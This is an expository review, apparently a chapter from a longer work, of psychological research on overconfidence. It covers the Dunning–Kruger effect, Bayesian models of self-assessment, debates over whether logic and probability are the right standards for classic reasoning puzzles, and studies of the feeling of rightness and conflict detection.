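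A better test is to look for signs that would not appear if everyone judged their own skill equally well. Danvers, in *What Replication Couldn't Tell Us*, describes two that researchers worked out in 2020. If the least skilled people have the least insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the line that relates estimates to skill. The line should also be nearly flat among low scorers, whose estimates would hardly depend on their skill, and steeper among high scorers. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for both signs in people's estimates of their own intelligence and found neither.

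### Money and the wish to look good

Low scorers might also know that they did badly and prefer not to admit it. Ehrlinger and colleagues tested this with 57 students who took a 20-question logic test. Before the students estimated their scores, the experimenter offered some of them $100 for an exactly correct estimate. Nobody won the money, and the offer did not make the estimates reliably more accurate. In the two groups combined, the bottom quarter got 41% of the questions right and estimated that they had got 60%.

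In another experiment, 42 students took a logic test, and some of them expected a professor to interview them about the reasons for their answers. Expecting an interview did not make students more modest either, and low scorers who expected one ranked themselves higher than those who did not. Both samples were small, but neither experiment supports the idea that low scorers are hiding what they know.

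Ehrlinger and colleagues also asked which mistaken belief makes low scorers rank themselves too high. Using data from four earlier tests, they calculated how much weight people gave to their estimates of their own score and of the average score when ranking themselves. They then replaced one estimate at a time with the true figure. On average, the bottom quarter had placed their test performance at the 58th percentile, but it was actually at the 13th. Correcting their estimates of their own scores lowered the predicted percentile to the 28th, while correcting only their estimates of the average score raised it to the 63rd, because they had overestimated other people too.

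This analysis attributes the error to low scorers' beliefs about themselves. It doesn't rule out the regression explanation, which also predicts that low scorers will overestimate their own scores.

### A model of how people estimate their scores

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, tested directly whether low scorers have less insight. They built a mathematical model of a person who estimates her score by Bayes' rule:

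1. Before the test, she has a belief about her own ability. It covers a range of possible levels around an average, which the researchers call μ.
2. After each question, she forms an impression of whether her answer was right. The impression is wrong with probability ε. If ε is 0 she always knows, and if ε is 0.5 she might as well toss a coin.
3. She updates her belief about her ability from these impressions, allowing for how unreliable they are. The less she can trust them, the more she relies on what she believed before.
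4. She turns the updated belief into an estimate of her score.

If she has probability p of answering a question correctly, the probability that she will think she got it right is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The part before the plus sign covers right answers that she recognizes as right, and the part after it covers wrong answers that she mistakes for right ones. If ε is 0.4, a weak student who gets 30% of the questions right will think she got 46% right (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), and a strong student who gets 80% right will think she got 56% right. Their performances differ by 50 percentage points, but their impressions differ by only 10.

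In simulations, Jansen and colleagues found that low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves even if ε is 0 for everyone, because both groups give some weight to their prior beliefs. Raising μ raises everyone's estimates, and raising ε makes the estimates of low and high scorers more alike. With the right values, the model can produce the familiar chart even if everyone judges their answers equally well. This is also regression, but it happens in people's reasoning about themselves, whereas Krueger and Mueller were concerned with noise in the researchers' measurements.

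To represent Kruger and Dunning's claim, the researchers made a variant in which ε falls as the score rises:

ε = ε0 − α × (score / maximum score)

Here ε0 is the error rate of someone with no right answers, and α is how much lower the rate is for someone with a perfect score. If α is 0, everyone has the same error rate.

They then repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's experiments online, using the closest versions they could obtain of the original 20-question tests. They excluded people who misunderstood the instructions or finished in under five minutes, so that they would not mistake careless participants for poor reasoners. In the logic study, the remaining 3,543 people scored 9.45 out of 20 on average and estimated that they had scored 10.86.

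The researchers compared the models with people's estimates at every score. When they grouped people into quarters, as in the familiar chart, the two models' predictions looked almost the same. The best fits for the logic study were as follows.

| | Same error rate for everyone | Error rate depends on score |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ε | 0.45 | 0.5 − 0.15 × (score / 20) |
| Average prior belief, μ | −0.10 | −0.15 |
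| Sum of squared errors | 55,801 | 54,912 |
| Bayesian information criterion | 19,847 | 19,798 |

The Bayesian information criterion measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so a lower figure is better. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under one model to its probability under the other. Its logarithm was 26.15 in favor of the variant. If this is a natural logarithm, as seems likely from the other figures, the data are more than 200 billion times as probable if error rates depend on scores. In the grammar study, with 3,515 people, the log Bayes factor was 16.14 in favor of the same model.

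The evidence for a difference is therefore very strong, but the difference is modest. Letting the error rate vary reduced the sum of squared errors by only 1.6%. The fitted error rate is 0.5 − 0.15 × 4/20 = 0.47 for someone who scored 4 out of 20, and 0.5 − 0.15 × 16/20 = 0.38 for someone who scored 16. According to the model, the low scorer correctly judges whether an answer is right 53% of the time and the high scorer 62%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so even people who reason well are poor at telling which of their answers are right.

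An effect this small is hard to detect. Before the main experiments, Jansen and colleagues used pilot data to simulate studies of 4,000 people each, and only about 82% of the simulated logic studies favored the variant. Kruger and Dunning tested 45 students on the LSAT questions, so they had no realistic chance of distinguishing the two explanations. A study with a much smaller sample than Jansen and colleagues used could also easily miss the bend in the line that Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for.

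The error rates are estimates from a model, because participants estimated only their total score and nobody observed how they judged each answer. Jansen and colleagues show that changing how firmly people hold their prior beliefs has nearly the same effect as changing ε, so low scorers might notice their mistakes as often as others do but revise their opinion of themselves less.

The model may also understate the problem for puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The researchers capped error rates at 50%, but Kruger and Dunning's untrained low scorers misjudged 65% of their own answers to the card problems.

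### Turning the chart around

In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about who is most overconfident by reanalysing existing data. They object that sorting people by test score puts the unlucky ones at the bottom. They start from the idea of sorting people by how well they expected to do, then also allow for randomness in both scores and expectations. Among several thousand participants in a large replication of Kruger and Dunning's work, those with high expectations performed better and were also more overconfident.

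Simply sorting the same students in the invented class by their guesses would create a new illusion, that the most confident people are the most overconfident. The students who guessed that they were at the 82nd percentile were on average at about the 56th, so they overestimated themselves by 26 points. Those who guessed the 42nd were on average at the 44th. Dawson and de Meza try to avoid this illusion by treating both kinds of randomness equally, but any such correction depends on how much of the scatter it attributes to each kind.

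Their finding also fits a theory they propose in their paper *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (2026), that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability because acting on too high an opinion of oneself harms capable people less. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* presents the result as a reversal of the famous claim.

Dawson and de Meza's result is compatible with some of what Jansen and colleagues found, because the first concerns how far people overestimate themselves and the second concerns how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. A good reasoner could be slightly better at spotting her mistakes and still be too optimistic about her score.

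### What survives

Regression to the mean makes low scorers look too confident and high scorers too modest, but it doesn't change a group's average error. It therefore cannot explain why the people who took the CRT online overestimated their scores on average. Their error could still have come from reasonable expectations about a test that turned out to be unusually hard.

Regression also cannot explain Kruger and Dunning's training result, because it would have affected the trained and untrained students equally. So at least on the card problems, low scorers were overconfident partly because they did not know how to solve them.

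Luck on a single test matters less when people have a long record. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, whose official Elo ratings depend on their results over many games. On average, they put their ability 89 points above their ratings. By the usual Elo formula, a player who overestimates by that much would expect to win about 62% of the points against an opponent with the same rating, instead of the correct 50%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* calls the results perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning-Kruger effect. However, the average shows only that players overrate themselves in general.

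The popular idea that the least competent people are the most sure of themselves has much less support. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, describes research by Hall and Smith in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it. Someone who can't name an official may notice that no answer comes to mind, but people working on the card problems get no such warning. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* cites a 2011 study by Miller and Geraci in which weak students overestimated their results more than strong students did, but were less confident in their predictions.

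## Are formal logic and probability theory the right standard?

Researchers can call people overconfident only if the answers marked wrong really are wrong. Suppose a student interprets ten card problems differently from the researchers and answers each one sensibly under her interpretation. She says she got all ten right, and the researchers score her at zero. They would record the largest overestimation the test allows, even though she judged her own reasoning correctly.

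Gigerenzer (1991) claims in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning, including overconfidence, do not violate probability theory. The card task and the Linda problem provide the best support for this kind of objection.

### Card choices as a search for evidence

The textbook answer to Wason's card task is to turn the A and the 4, because only those cards could break the rule. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, connect this standard to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute general laws but never confirm them. Many later philosophers of science think evidence can also make a law more probable. On that view, a good experiment is one the researcher expects to greatly reduce her uncertainty, and Oaksford and Chater argue that people choose cards the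 same way.

Their everyday example is the rule that if you eat tripe, you feel sick. A researcher could question someone who ate tripe (the A card), someone who didn't (the B), someone who feels sick (the 7) or someone who feels well (the 4). Suppose 100 people in 1,000 ate tripe, and 10% of the others feel sick anyway. The researcher thinks it equally likely that the rule always holds and that tripe makes no difference.

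If the rule holds, all 100 tripe eaters feel sick, and so do 90 of the other 900 people. So 100 of the 190 sick people, or 53%, ate tripe. If tripe makes no difference, only 10% of the sick people ate it. A sick person's answer is therefore quite informative. A person who feels well could refute the rule by saying that she ate tripe, but this will rarely happen, because none of the well people ate tripe if the rule holds and only 10% did if tripe makes no difference.

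Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(H) × log₂ P(H)

The sum runs over the competing hypotheses. The uncertainty is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis is certain. The calculation for the sick person is as follows.

1. The probability that she ate tripe is about 31%, the average of 53% and 10%. If she did, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the tripe rule from 50% to 84%, which leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty.
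2. The probability that she did not eat tripe is about 69%. In that case, the probability of the tripe rule falls to 34%, which leaves 0.93 bits.
3. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.31 × 0.63 + 0.69 × 0.93 ≈ 0.84 bits, so questioning her should remove about 0.16 bits.

The table gives the same calculation for all four people, and repeats it for a world in which half the population ate tripe and half of the rest feel sick. Oaksford and Chater collected 34 tests with 845 participants, and the last column shows how often those participants chose the matching card.

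| Card | Person | Bits removed, 10% world | Bits removed, 50% world | Participants choosing the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ate tripe | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 7 | Feels sick | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| 4 | Feels well | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| B | Did not eat tripe | 0 | 0 | 16% |

When tripe and sickness are both rare, the most informative cards are also the ones people choose most often. When both are common, the 4 is far more informative than the 7. Oaksford and Chater's defence therefore depends on people assuming that the things in the rule are rare. They argue that this assumption is a sensible default, because the properties that matter in everyday causal rules usually are rare.

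But odd numbers are not rare. If a fifth of letters are vowels and half of numbers are odd, the same calculation gives 0.11 bits for the 4 and 0.02 for the 7. Someone who turns the 7 may be following a habit that works well elsewhere, but the 7 is a poor choice for these cards. The defence also assumes that people are using the cards as a sample to learn about a general rule. If the question is only whether the rule is true of these four cards, turning the 7 is pointless.

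In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater replied to other critics of their account. By their description, Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic, and Evans and Over argued that the model was normatively wrong and did not fit some of the data. Oaksford and Chater modified the model to address the poor fit. A later review, *Optimal data selection*, concludes that some version of the model is still the best account of the task.

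A good fit does not show that people are looking for information, however. If the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", people tend to turn over the A and the 2, which is the logically correct choice. Oaksford and Chater explain this by noting that "not a 2" covers many numbers and so is not rare. But people may simply be choosing the cards the rule mentions, a tendency Evans and Lynch called matching bias.

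### What "if" can mean

People may also understand the rule differently from how the experimenter intended. A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can watch television" usually also means that the child can't watch television if the room is untidy. If the card rule works both ways, any of the four cards could break it, so the right answer would be to turn them all.

The popular answers are correct only on the further assumption that the rule is about the side facing up. If the rule means only that a vowel facing up has an odd number underneath, turning A alone is correct. If it also means that an odd number facing up has a vowel underneath, turning A and 7 is correct. In an early set of results that Oaksford and Chater cite, 46% of people chose the equivalent of A and 7, 33% chose A alone and 4% gave the textbook answer. So most people gave an answer that some reading could justify,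 but the phrase "on one side" gives little reason to read the rule as being only about the side facing up.

Clearer instructions should help if misreading is the main problem. Three of the studies in Oaksford and Chater's collection asked some people to test whether the rule was true and others to look for violations of it. In the pooled results, 13 of 105 people (12%) chose the equivalent of the 4 when testing the rule, and 17 of 105 (16%) did when looking for violations. The improvement was small, even though the second group was almost told what to look for.

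### What "probable" can mean

In the Linda problem, wording matters much more. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that people who call Linda a feminist bank teller are often not judging mathematical probability. In ordinary speech, "probable" can also mean plausible or supported by the evidence. The problem opens with a description of Linda's character, which would be pointless if the answer followed from the conjunction rule alone. Because people expect the information they are given to be relevant, they choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description matter.

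To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the problem to an imaginary foreigner who did not know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Another 20 students paraphrased "frequency" in a version about how many women fit each description. Of their 55 paraphrases, 54 were mathematical, and none of these students violated the conjunction rule.

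"Linda is a bank teller" is ambiguous too. Next to "bank teller and feminist", it can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, and 6 of 17 students told Hertwig and Gigerenzer that they had understood it this way. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, add a third ambiguous word, "and". A shop that employs "students and pensioners" need not employ anyone who is both.

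Researchers have tried to rule out these readings by changing the problem. The table shows the proportion of people who violated the conjunction rule in the standard version and in each changed version.

| Change | Experiment | Standard | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Tversky and Kahneman | 89% | 57% |
| Ask which description people would bet on to win $10 | Tversky and Kahneman | 89% | 56% |
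| First ask how well Linda fits each description | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 88% | 59% |
| Ask how many of 200 such women fit each description | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 88% | 13% |

The last change has the largest effect, but it replaces the word "probability" and also has participants give numbers instead of a ranking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that asking for numbers accounts for almost half of the improvement. When they described the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 67% of participants still violated the rule.

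The betting version is the best evidence that many people do make a mistake. It doesn't use the word "probable", and a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does. More than half still chose the feminist bank teller, though some may have thought that "bank teller" excluded feminists.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar error in a problem that doesn't describe a person. People chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About two thirds preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't come up without it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that people may have thought they were betting on the number of each color, in which case the longer sequence would be the better bet.

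The wording of the Linda problem explains much of the error, but probably not all of it. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people which meaning of "bank teller" they had in mind. While 52% violated the conjunction rule, only 26% did so while accepting that a bank teller might or might not be a feminist.

### Cohen's argument about competence

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated* (Cohen, 2012), a reprint of an article from 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen makes a more general objection. He argues that no experiment could show that people's underlying competence in reasoning is faulty. The idea of competence comes from linguistics. English speakers know the grammar of English even though they make slips, and linguists work out that grammar from which sentences sound right to them. Cohen's argument runs roughly as follows:

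1. The only way to justify a rule of reasoning is to show that it fits people's considered intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning must rely on the same intuitions.
3. So the rules that people ought to follow are the rules that make up their competence.
4. If someone gives a wrong answer, she must have made a slip or lacked some special training. Otherwise, the experimenter must have applied the wrong rule.

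The first step of Cohen's argument is the weakest. Some gamblers believe that black is due after a run of reds, and may still believe it after thinking it over. If considered intuitions alone justified a rule, the gamblers' rule would be right for them. Cohen could reply that they would give it up if they reflected enough, but then his argument would be more about idealized thinkers than about the people in the experiments.

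People can be overconfident even if Cohen is right. A fluent English speaker can be sure she typed a sentence correctly even though she left out a word. Likewise, someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may be perfectly competent at arithmetic and still wrongly believe this answer is right. Cohen's argument therefore undermines the findings only where the experimenter applied the wrong rule.

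### Do people accept the rules?

One way to check a rule is to explain it to people who break it and see whether they change their minds. Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais had shown that people often break this rule. In a version of his example, a person draws one of 100 tickets and chooses first between options A and B, then between C and D.

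| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million dollars, but prefer D to C. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Allais thought it reasonable to violate the principle for the sake of certainty.

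Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people an argument against the choices they had made and let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. The share of people who violated the principle was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments. Of the 60 people who had violated it at first, 32 switched to following it, but 33 of the 87 who had followed it began to violate it after reading Allais's argument.

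Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the principle. In their experiment, 83% of participants said they wanted their choices to follow it, and most of them then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle.

These results show that people do not simply defer to a rule that an expert explains. But the sure-thing principle is more disputable than the rules behind the reasoning puzzles, such as the conjunction rule and the definition of a valid argument, because only the sure-thing principle concerns what a person should prefer. An invalid argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion even if everybody finds it convincing.

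The evidence from the reasoning puzzles themselves is mixed. Most of the students who read both arguments about Linda preferred the invalid one, though they may have taken "probable" to mean plausible. But in Kruger and Dunning's card study, low scorers rejected nearly all their wrong answers after ten minutes of training. They may have accepted the rule or just learned what the researchers wanted. In *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, Dawes (2000) argues that people are much better at recognizing justified conclusions than at producing them. He suggests that they often fail because they consider only part of a problem, which would make their wrong answers mistakes by their own standards.

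Stanovich and West (2000) argued that if a standard is right, people who understand a problem better should be more likely to follow it. Students with higher scores on college admission tests gave the textbook answer more often on the abstract card task, on syllogisms and on the Linda problem. That counts against the idea that the usual non-textbook answers come from a more sophisticated understanding. However, these students may also be better at guessing what a researcher wants, and on some problems about base rates they were no more likely to give the textbook answer.

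### Which findings depend on the standard

The objections apply more to some of the five standard problems than to others. For each problem, the table gives a reading that would make a common wrong answer right.

| Problem | Common answer | Reading that would make it right | Does the wording allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | A and 7 | Which cards tell you most about a general rule whose terms are rare? | Only if the rule is not limited to the four cards |
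| Linda | Feminist bank teller | Which description is more plausible? | Yes |
| Medical test | 90% | How often does the test detect the disease? | No |
| Whale syllogism | Valid | Is the conclusion true? | Only if the instructions don't ask what follows from the premises |
| Bat and ball | 10 cents | What does the ball cost if the bat costs a dollar? | No |

Gigerenzer argues that neglecting base rates, like some other supposed errors, does not violate probability theory. In practice, a doctor may have good reason to ignore the rate in the general population, because patients who come in with symptoms are more likely to be ill. But the medical problem specifies a person picked at random, so this defence doesn't apply. Hertwig and Gigerenzer note that people solve such problems more often when the figures are given as counts of people, which require fewer steps of calculation. Using counts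 does not change the right answer.

Gigerenzer also distinguishes the probability of a single event from a frequency. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events. On that view, it is hard to say that someone who is 90% confident in one particular answer is mistaken. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite experiments in which overconfidence disappeared when people estimated their total score instead of rating their confidence in each answer. But in the studies of the card task and the CRT, people overestimated their total scores too.

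The CRT results therefore do not depend on a disputed standard. The results from law-school admission questions do not either, provided that the questions clearly ask what follows from the information given. The results of any study that measured people's confidence in their answers to the Linda problem would depend heavily on how people understood the problem.

Kruger and Dunning's card study is the most open to challenge of the overconfidence findings, because some participants may have given sensible answers to a different question. But people can choose cards sensibly and still be too confident. Someone who turns over the A and the 7 may learn something about the rule, but she is wrong if she is sure that these cards will settle whether it is true, because the 4 could still have a vowel on the back.

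## Why do wrong answers feel right?

Most people who say that the ball costs 10 cents could find their mistake by adding two prices. They may not bother partly because the answer already feels right. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare how people monitor their own thinking to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off. People who feel sure of an answer give it and stop thinking, while those who feel unsure think more, ask for help or give up.

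People can stop thinking too early when they feel sure for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Similarly, a thermostat with a bad sensor can switch off the furnace while the room is still cold.

### From the first answer to the final one

In Ackerman and Thompson's account, someone who meets a problem like the bat-and-ball goes through these steps:

1. An answer comes to mind almost at once, together with a feeling of rightness, the sense that it is correct.
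2. If the feeling is strong, she spends little time checking. If it is weak, she is more likely to reconsider.
3. If she reconsiders, her confidence in the possible answers changes as she works, until one of them seems good enough.
4. She gives that answer and has some final level of confidence in it.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook studied this process in 2011 with the two-response method. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. They then answer the same problem again, taking as long as they like. The researchers record how long each participant spends rethinking and whether the answer changes.

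The method works only if the first answer is quick, so researchers often set a deadline or occupy people's memory with another task. In *Adieu Bias*, an experiment with French speakers, participants saw the first sentence of a problem for two seconds, then a visual pattern for two seconds as part of a memory task, and then the whole problem.

The stronger the feeling of rightness, the less time people spend rethinking and the less often they change their answer. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) reports that researchers have found this with syllogisms, card problems and problems about base rates.

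When people are asked to answer a problem twice, they often give the same answer, even with unlimited time to reconsider. When the final answer is right, the first one often was too. Ackerman and Thompson call this one of the method's most surprising findings. It conflicts with the assumption, examined by Bago and De Neys (2017), that people first think of the intuitive answer and reach the right one only by correcting it. The crossed-out answers on Frederick's test sheets show that some people do correct themselves, but others apparently don't need to.

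Ackerman and Thompson suggest three reasons why someone who could solve a CRT problem might still get it wrong. Her first answer may feel right, it may feel doubtful but good enough for her purposes, or she may not care enough to spend more time on it. Only the first reason explains overconfidence, because in the other two cases she would know that her answer might be wrong.

### What makes an answer feel right

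Quick answers tend to feel right. Speed itself contributes to this feeling, though some of the link could arise because easy problems produce both quick answers and justified confidence. Topolinski and Reber showed people anagrams, equations and word puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Ackerman and Thompson report that people accepted both right and wrong solutions more often when they appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300.

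How right an answer feels seems to depend on how fast people think of it, not on how fast they can enter it. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, 2023) varied how long it took participants to enter their answers and found no evidence that this changed the feeling of rightness or how much people reconsidered.

Speed is a particularly bad guide to accuracy on problems with a tempting wrong answer. Coutinho and colleagues note that people produce tempting wrong answers faster than right answers or other wrong ones. That may be why the low scorers in their study seemed to judge tempting errors to be right more often than other errors.

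People can take a similar shortcut with syllogisms. Suppose some of the artists are beekeepers and all of the chemists are artists. A person can copy "some" from the weaker premise and conclude that some of the beekeepers are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the artists who keep bees may not include any chemists. In a book chapter also titled *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment from the 2011 study in which people judged conclusions faster, felt surer of their judgments and reconsidered them less when the conclusions fitted this shortcut, whether or not the conclusions were valid.

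Familiarity also raises confidence. People are more confident when they reason about familiar things, although their background knowledge can lead them astray. Anagrams produce a similar error. HIWEN is harder to solve than HNWEI, but people judge it to be easier, presumably because they can pronounce it. (The solution to both is "whine".)

A weak feeling of rightness is sometimes a useful warning. In another experiment from 2011, Thompson and colleagues told people how many members of a group belonged to each of two types and then described one member. For instance, a group of 995 accountants and 5 painters might be paired with a description that suggests a painter. When the numbers and the description pointed to different answers, people answered more slowly, felt less sure, spent longer rethinking and changed their answers more often.

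However, the feeling itself may not be what makes people check. Being slow to answer may separately make them feel unsure and make them check. Wang and Thompson tried to test this by changing the feeling without changing the speed. Participants judged 32 syllogisms. After each answer, they saw a question containing an arbitrary percentage, either high (80% or 90%) or low (10% or 20%). They then rated how right their answer felt, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would like to try the problem again.

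High percentages raised the ratings but did not affect how often people wanted to try again. Slow answers went with lower ratings and more requests to try again. This suggests that speed affects the wish to try again more than the feeling of rightness does, though the percentages may have changed the ratings people gave without changing how sure they felt. The participants also never got to redo the problems, so the experiment measured only whether they said they wanted to.

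### Confidence after more thought

Shynkaruk and Thompson (2006), cited by Ackerman and Thompson, ran two experiments in which people judged the conclusion of each syllogism twice, once quickly and once after further thought, and rated their confidence both times. Confidence correlated weakly or not at all with accuracy. Extra time made people more confident but hardly more accurate. The researchers suggest that people decide quickly and then use the remaining time to find reasons for their decision.

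People were also more confident when the conclusion was believable or unbelievable than when it was neutral. In one syllogism from *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, the premises are that no ice cream is a "von" (a made-up word) and that some vons are hot, and the conclusion is that at least some ice cream isn't hot. The conclusion sounds right because everybody knows that ice cream isn't hot, but the premises could both be true even if all ice cream were hot. When a conclusion is absurd, people may feel equally sure that the argument fails. In Shynkaruk and Thompson's experiments, people were no more accurate with believable conclusions than with neutral ones, so at least part of their extra confidence was unjustified.

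People can think for a long time and still end up with low confidence. In Ackerman and Thompson's model, people lower their standards as time passes. Early on, they answer only if they feel sure, but after a long struggle they may settle for an answer they think has only a 20% chance of being right, even when they could answer "I don't know". Confidence in a particular answer can therefore grow while someone works on it, even though people are least confident in their answers to the problems that take them longest.

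People's final confidence in an answer affects whether they act on it. In experiments that Ackerman and Thompson review, participants decided, for example, whether to submit an answer for marking or whether to treat a patient for a fictitious disease. Confident participants acted on their answers whether or not the answers were right.

### Tricky problems and general knowledge

If a tempting answer produces false confidence, people should be better at spotting their errors on questions without a tempting answer. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tested this in four studies. In the first two, students in Heidelberg answered the three CRT problems and a general-knowledge quiz, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. The two tests were about equally hard. In the first study, the students got 62% of the CRT problems and 66% of the quiz questions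 right.

The other two studies compared tricky problems with similar ones that had no tempting wrong answer. In one of the third study's problems without a tempting answer, a cake and a piece of fruit cost $8.47 together, the cake costs $6.71, and people have to work out the price of the fruit. In the fourth study, each problem had a tricky version and a version in which the intuitive answer was right.

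| Study | Problems | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Resolution (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (59 students) | CRT | 8.49 | 6.82 | 1.67 |
| | General knowledge | 7.11 | 4.35 | 2.76 |
| 2 (90 students) | CRT | 7.99 | 6.56 | 1.43 |
| | General knowledge | 6.72 | 4.09 | 2.63 |
| 3 (101 people online) | Tricky | 8.05 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| | No intuitive answer | 7.33 | 5.37 | 1.96 |
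| 4 (139 students) | Tricky | 6.86 | 6.27 | 0.59 |
| | Intuitive answer right | 7.05 | 4.17 | 2.88 |

In the first two studies, students were about as confident in their wrong CRT answers as in their right quiz answers. They overestimated their CRT scores but underestimated their quiz scores. So the same people can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another that they find equally hard.

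In all four studies, resolution was lower on the tricky problems, but the evidence is stronger in some studies than in others. In the third, the statistical test included only the 15 people who had at least one right and one wrong answer on each kind of problem, and the difference was barely significant. In the fourth, the difference was much larger, but people rarely missed the easy versions. Those who did may have known they were guessing, which would make resolution on the easy versions look better.

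Mata also estimated how strongly the tempting answers attracted each participant in the fourth study. Suppose a person reasons past her first thought with probability C, and otherwise gives the intuitive answer with probability A. On the easy versions, both routes can lead to the right answer, while on the tricky versions she goes wrong by giving the intuitive one:

P(right on easy versions) = C + (1 − C) × A

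P(wrong on tricky versions) = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves C. On average, participants got about 84% of the easy versions right and 68% of the tricky versions wrong, which gives C ≈ 0.16 and A ≈ 0.81. On tricky problems, people with a higher C had better resolution (correlation of .22) and people with a higher A had worse resolution (−.24). Both correlations are weak, but their directions are consistent with the idea that being drawn to the tempting answer makes errors harder to notice.

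Mata's explanation is that people who give the tempting answer are usually unaware of any other. In an earlier study he cites, people became much less confident in their wrong answers when researchers showed them the right one, even though the researchers presented it only as a possible answer. People who solve a tricky problem have often noticed the tempting answer and rejected it. This may be why, in the first three studies, they were more confident than people who answered the other questions correctly.

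### Do people sense that something is wrong?

The psychologist Wim De Neys thinks people are more aware of their errors than their answers suggest. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* describes his hypothesis that people often sense the logical answer automatically on simple, common problems, but that a competing intuition may keep them from giving it.

The main evidence comes from comparing two versions of a problem. If the bat costs a dollar, rather than a dollar more than the ball, 10 cents is correct. People who give the intuitive answer to both versions tend to be slower and less confident on the version where it is wrong. According to *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, similar signs of conflict appear even when people have to hold something else in memory. These signs therefore probably don't result from careful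 checking.

Other evidence comes from tasks in which logic should not matter. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* reports that an argument's validity influences how much people like its conclusion and even how bright they think the text is. Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018) looked for the limits of this ability in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*. They found signs of conflict with both simple arguments of the form "if p then q; p; so q" and more difficult ones of the form "if p then q; not q; so not p".

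Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, offer a different explanation. They started from the finding that validity interferes when people judge only whether a conclusion is believable. Consider two invented arguments:

- If something is ice, it is hot. This is ice. So it is hot.
- If something is hot, it is ice. This is ice. So it is hot.

The conclusion is equally unbelievable in both arguments, but it follows from the premises only in the first. The premises of the second allow something to be ice without being hot. If people are sensitive to logic, only the first argument should make the conclusion harder to reject. But Ghasemi and colleagues found that invalid arguments with a valid-looking form interfered with this judgment as much as valid ones did.

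In a later paper, *Illusory intuitive inferences*, Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth (2023) attribute such effects to matching, the habit of judging an argument by its wording. This resembles the matching bias in the card task, where people choose the cards that the rule mentions. If this explanation is right, people's intuitions will not warn them about invalid arguments that look valid, which are the kind they most need to notice.

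Ghasemi and colleagues' result weakens the evidence from arguments more than the evidence from other problems. Matching the wording does not obviously help anyone find the answer of 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, so it would not explain why some people solve such problems under time pressure. Each side may be right about different tasks.

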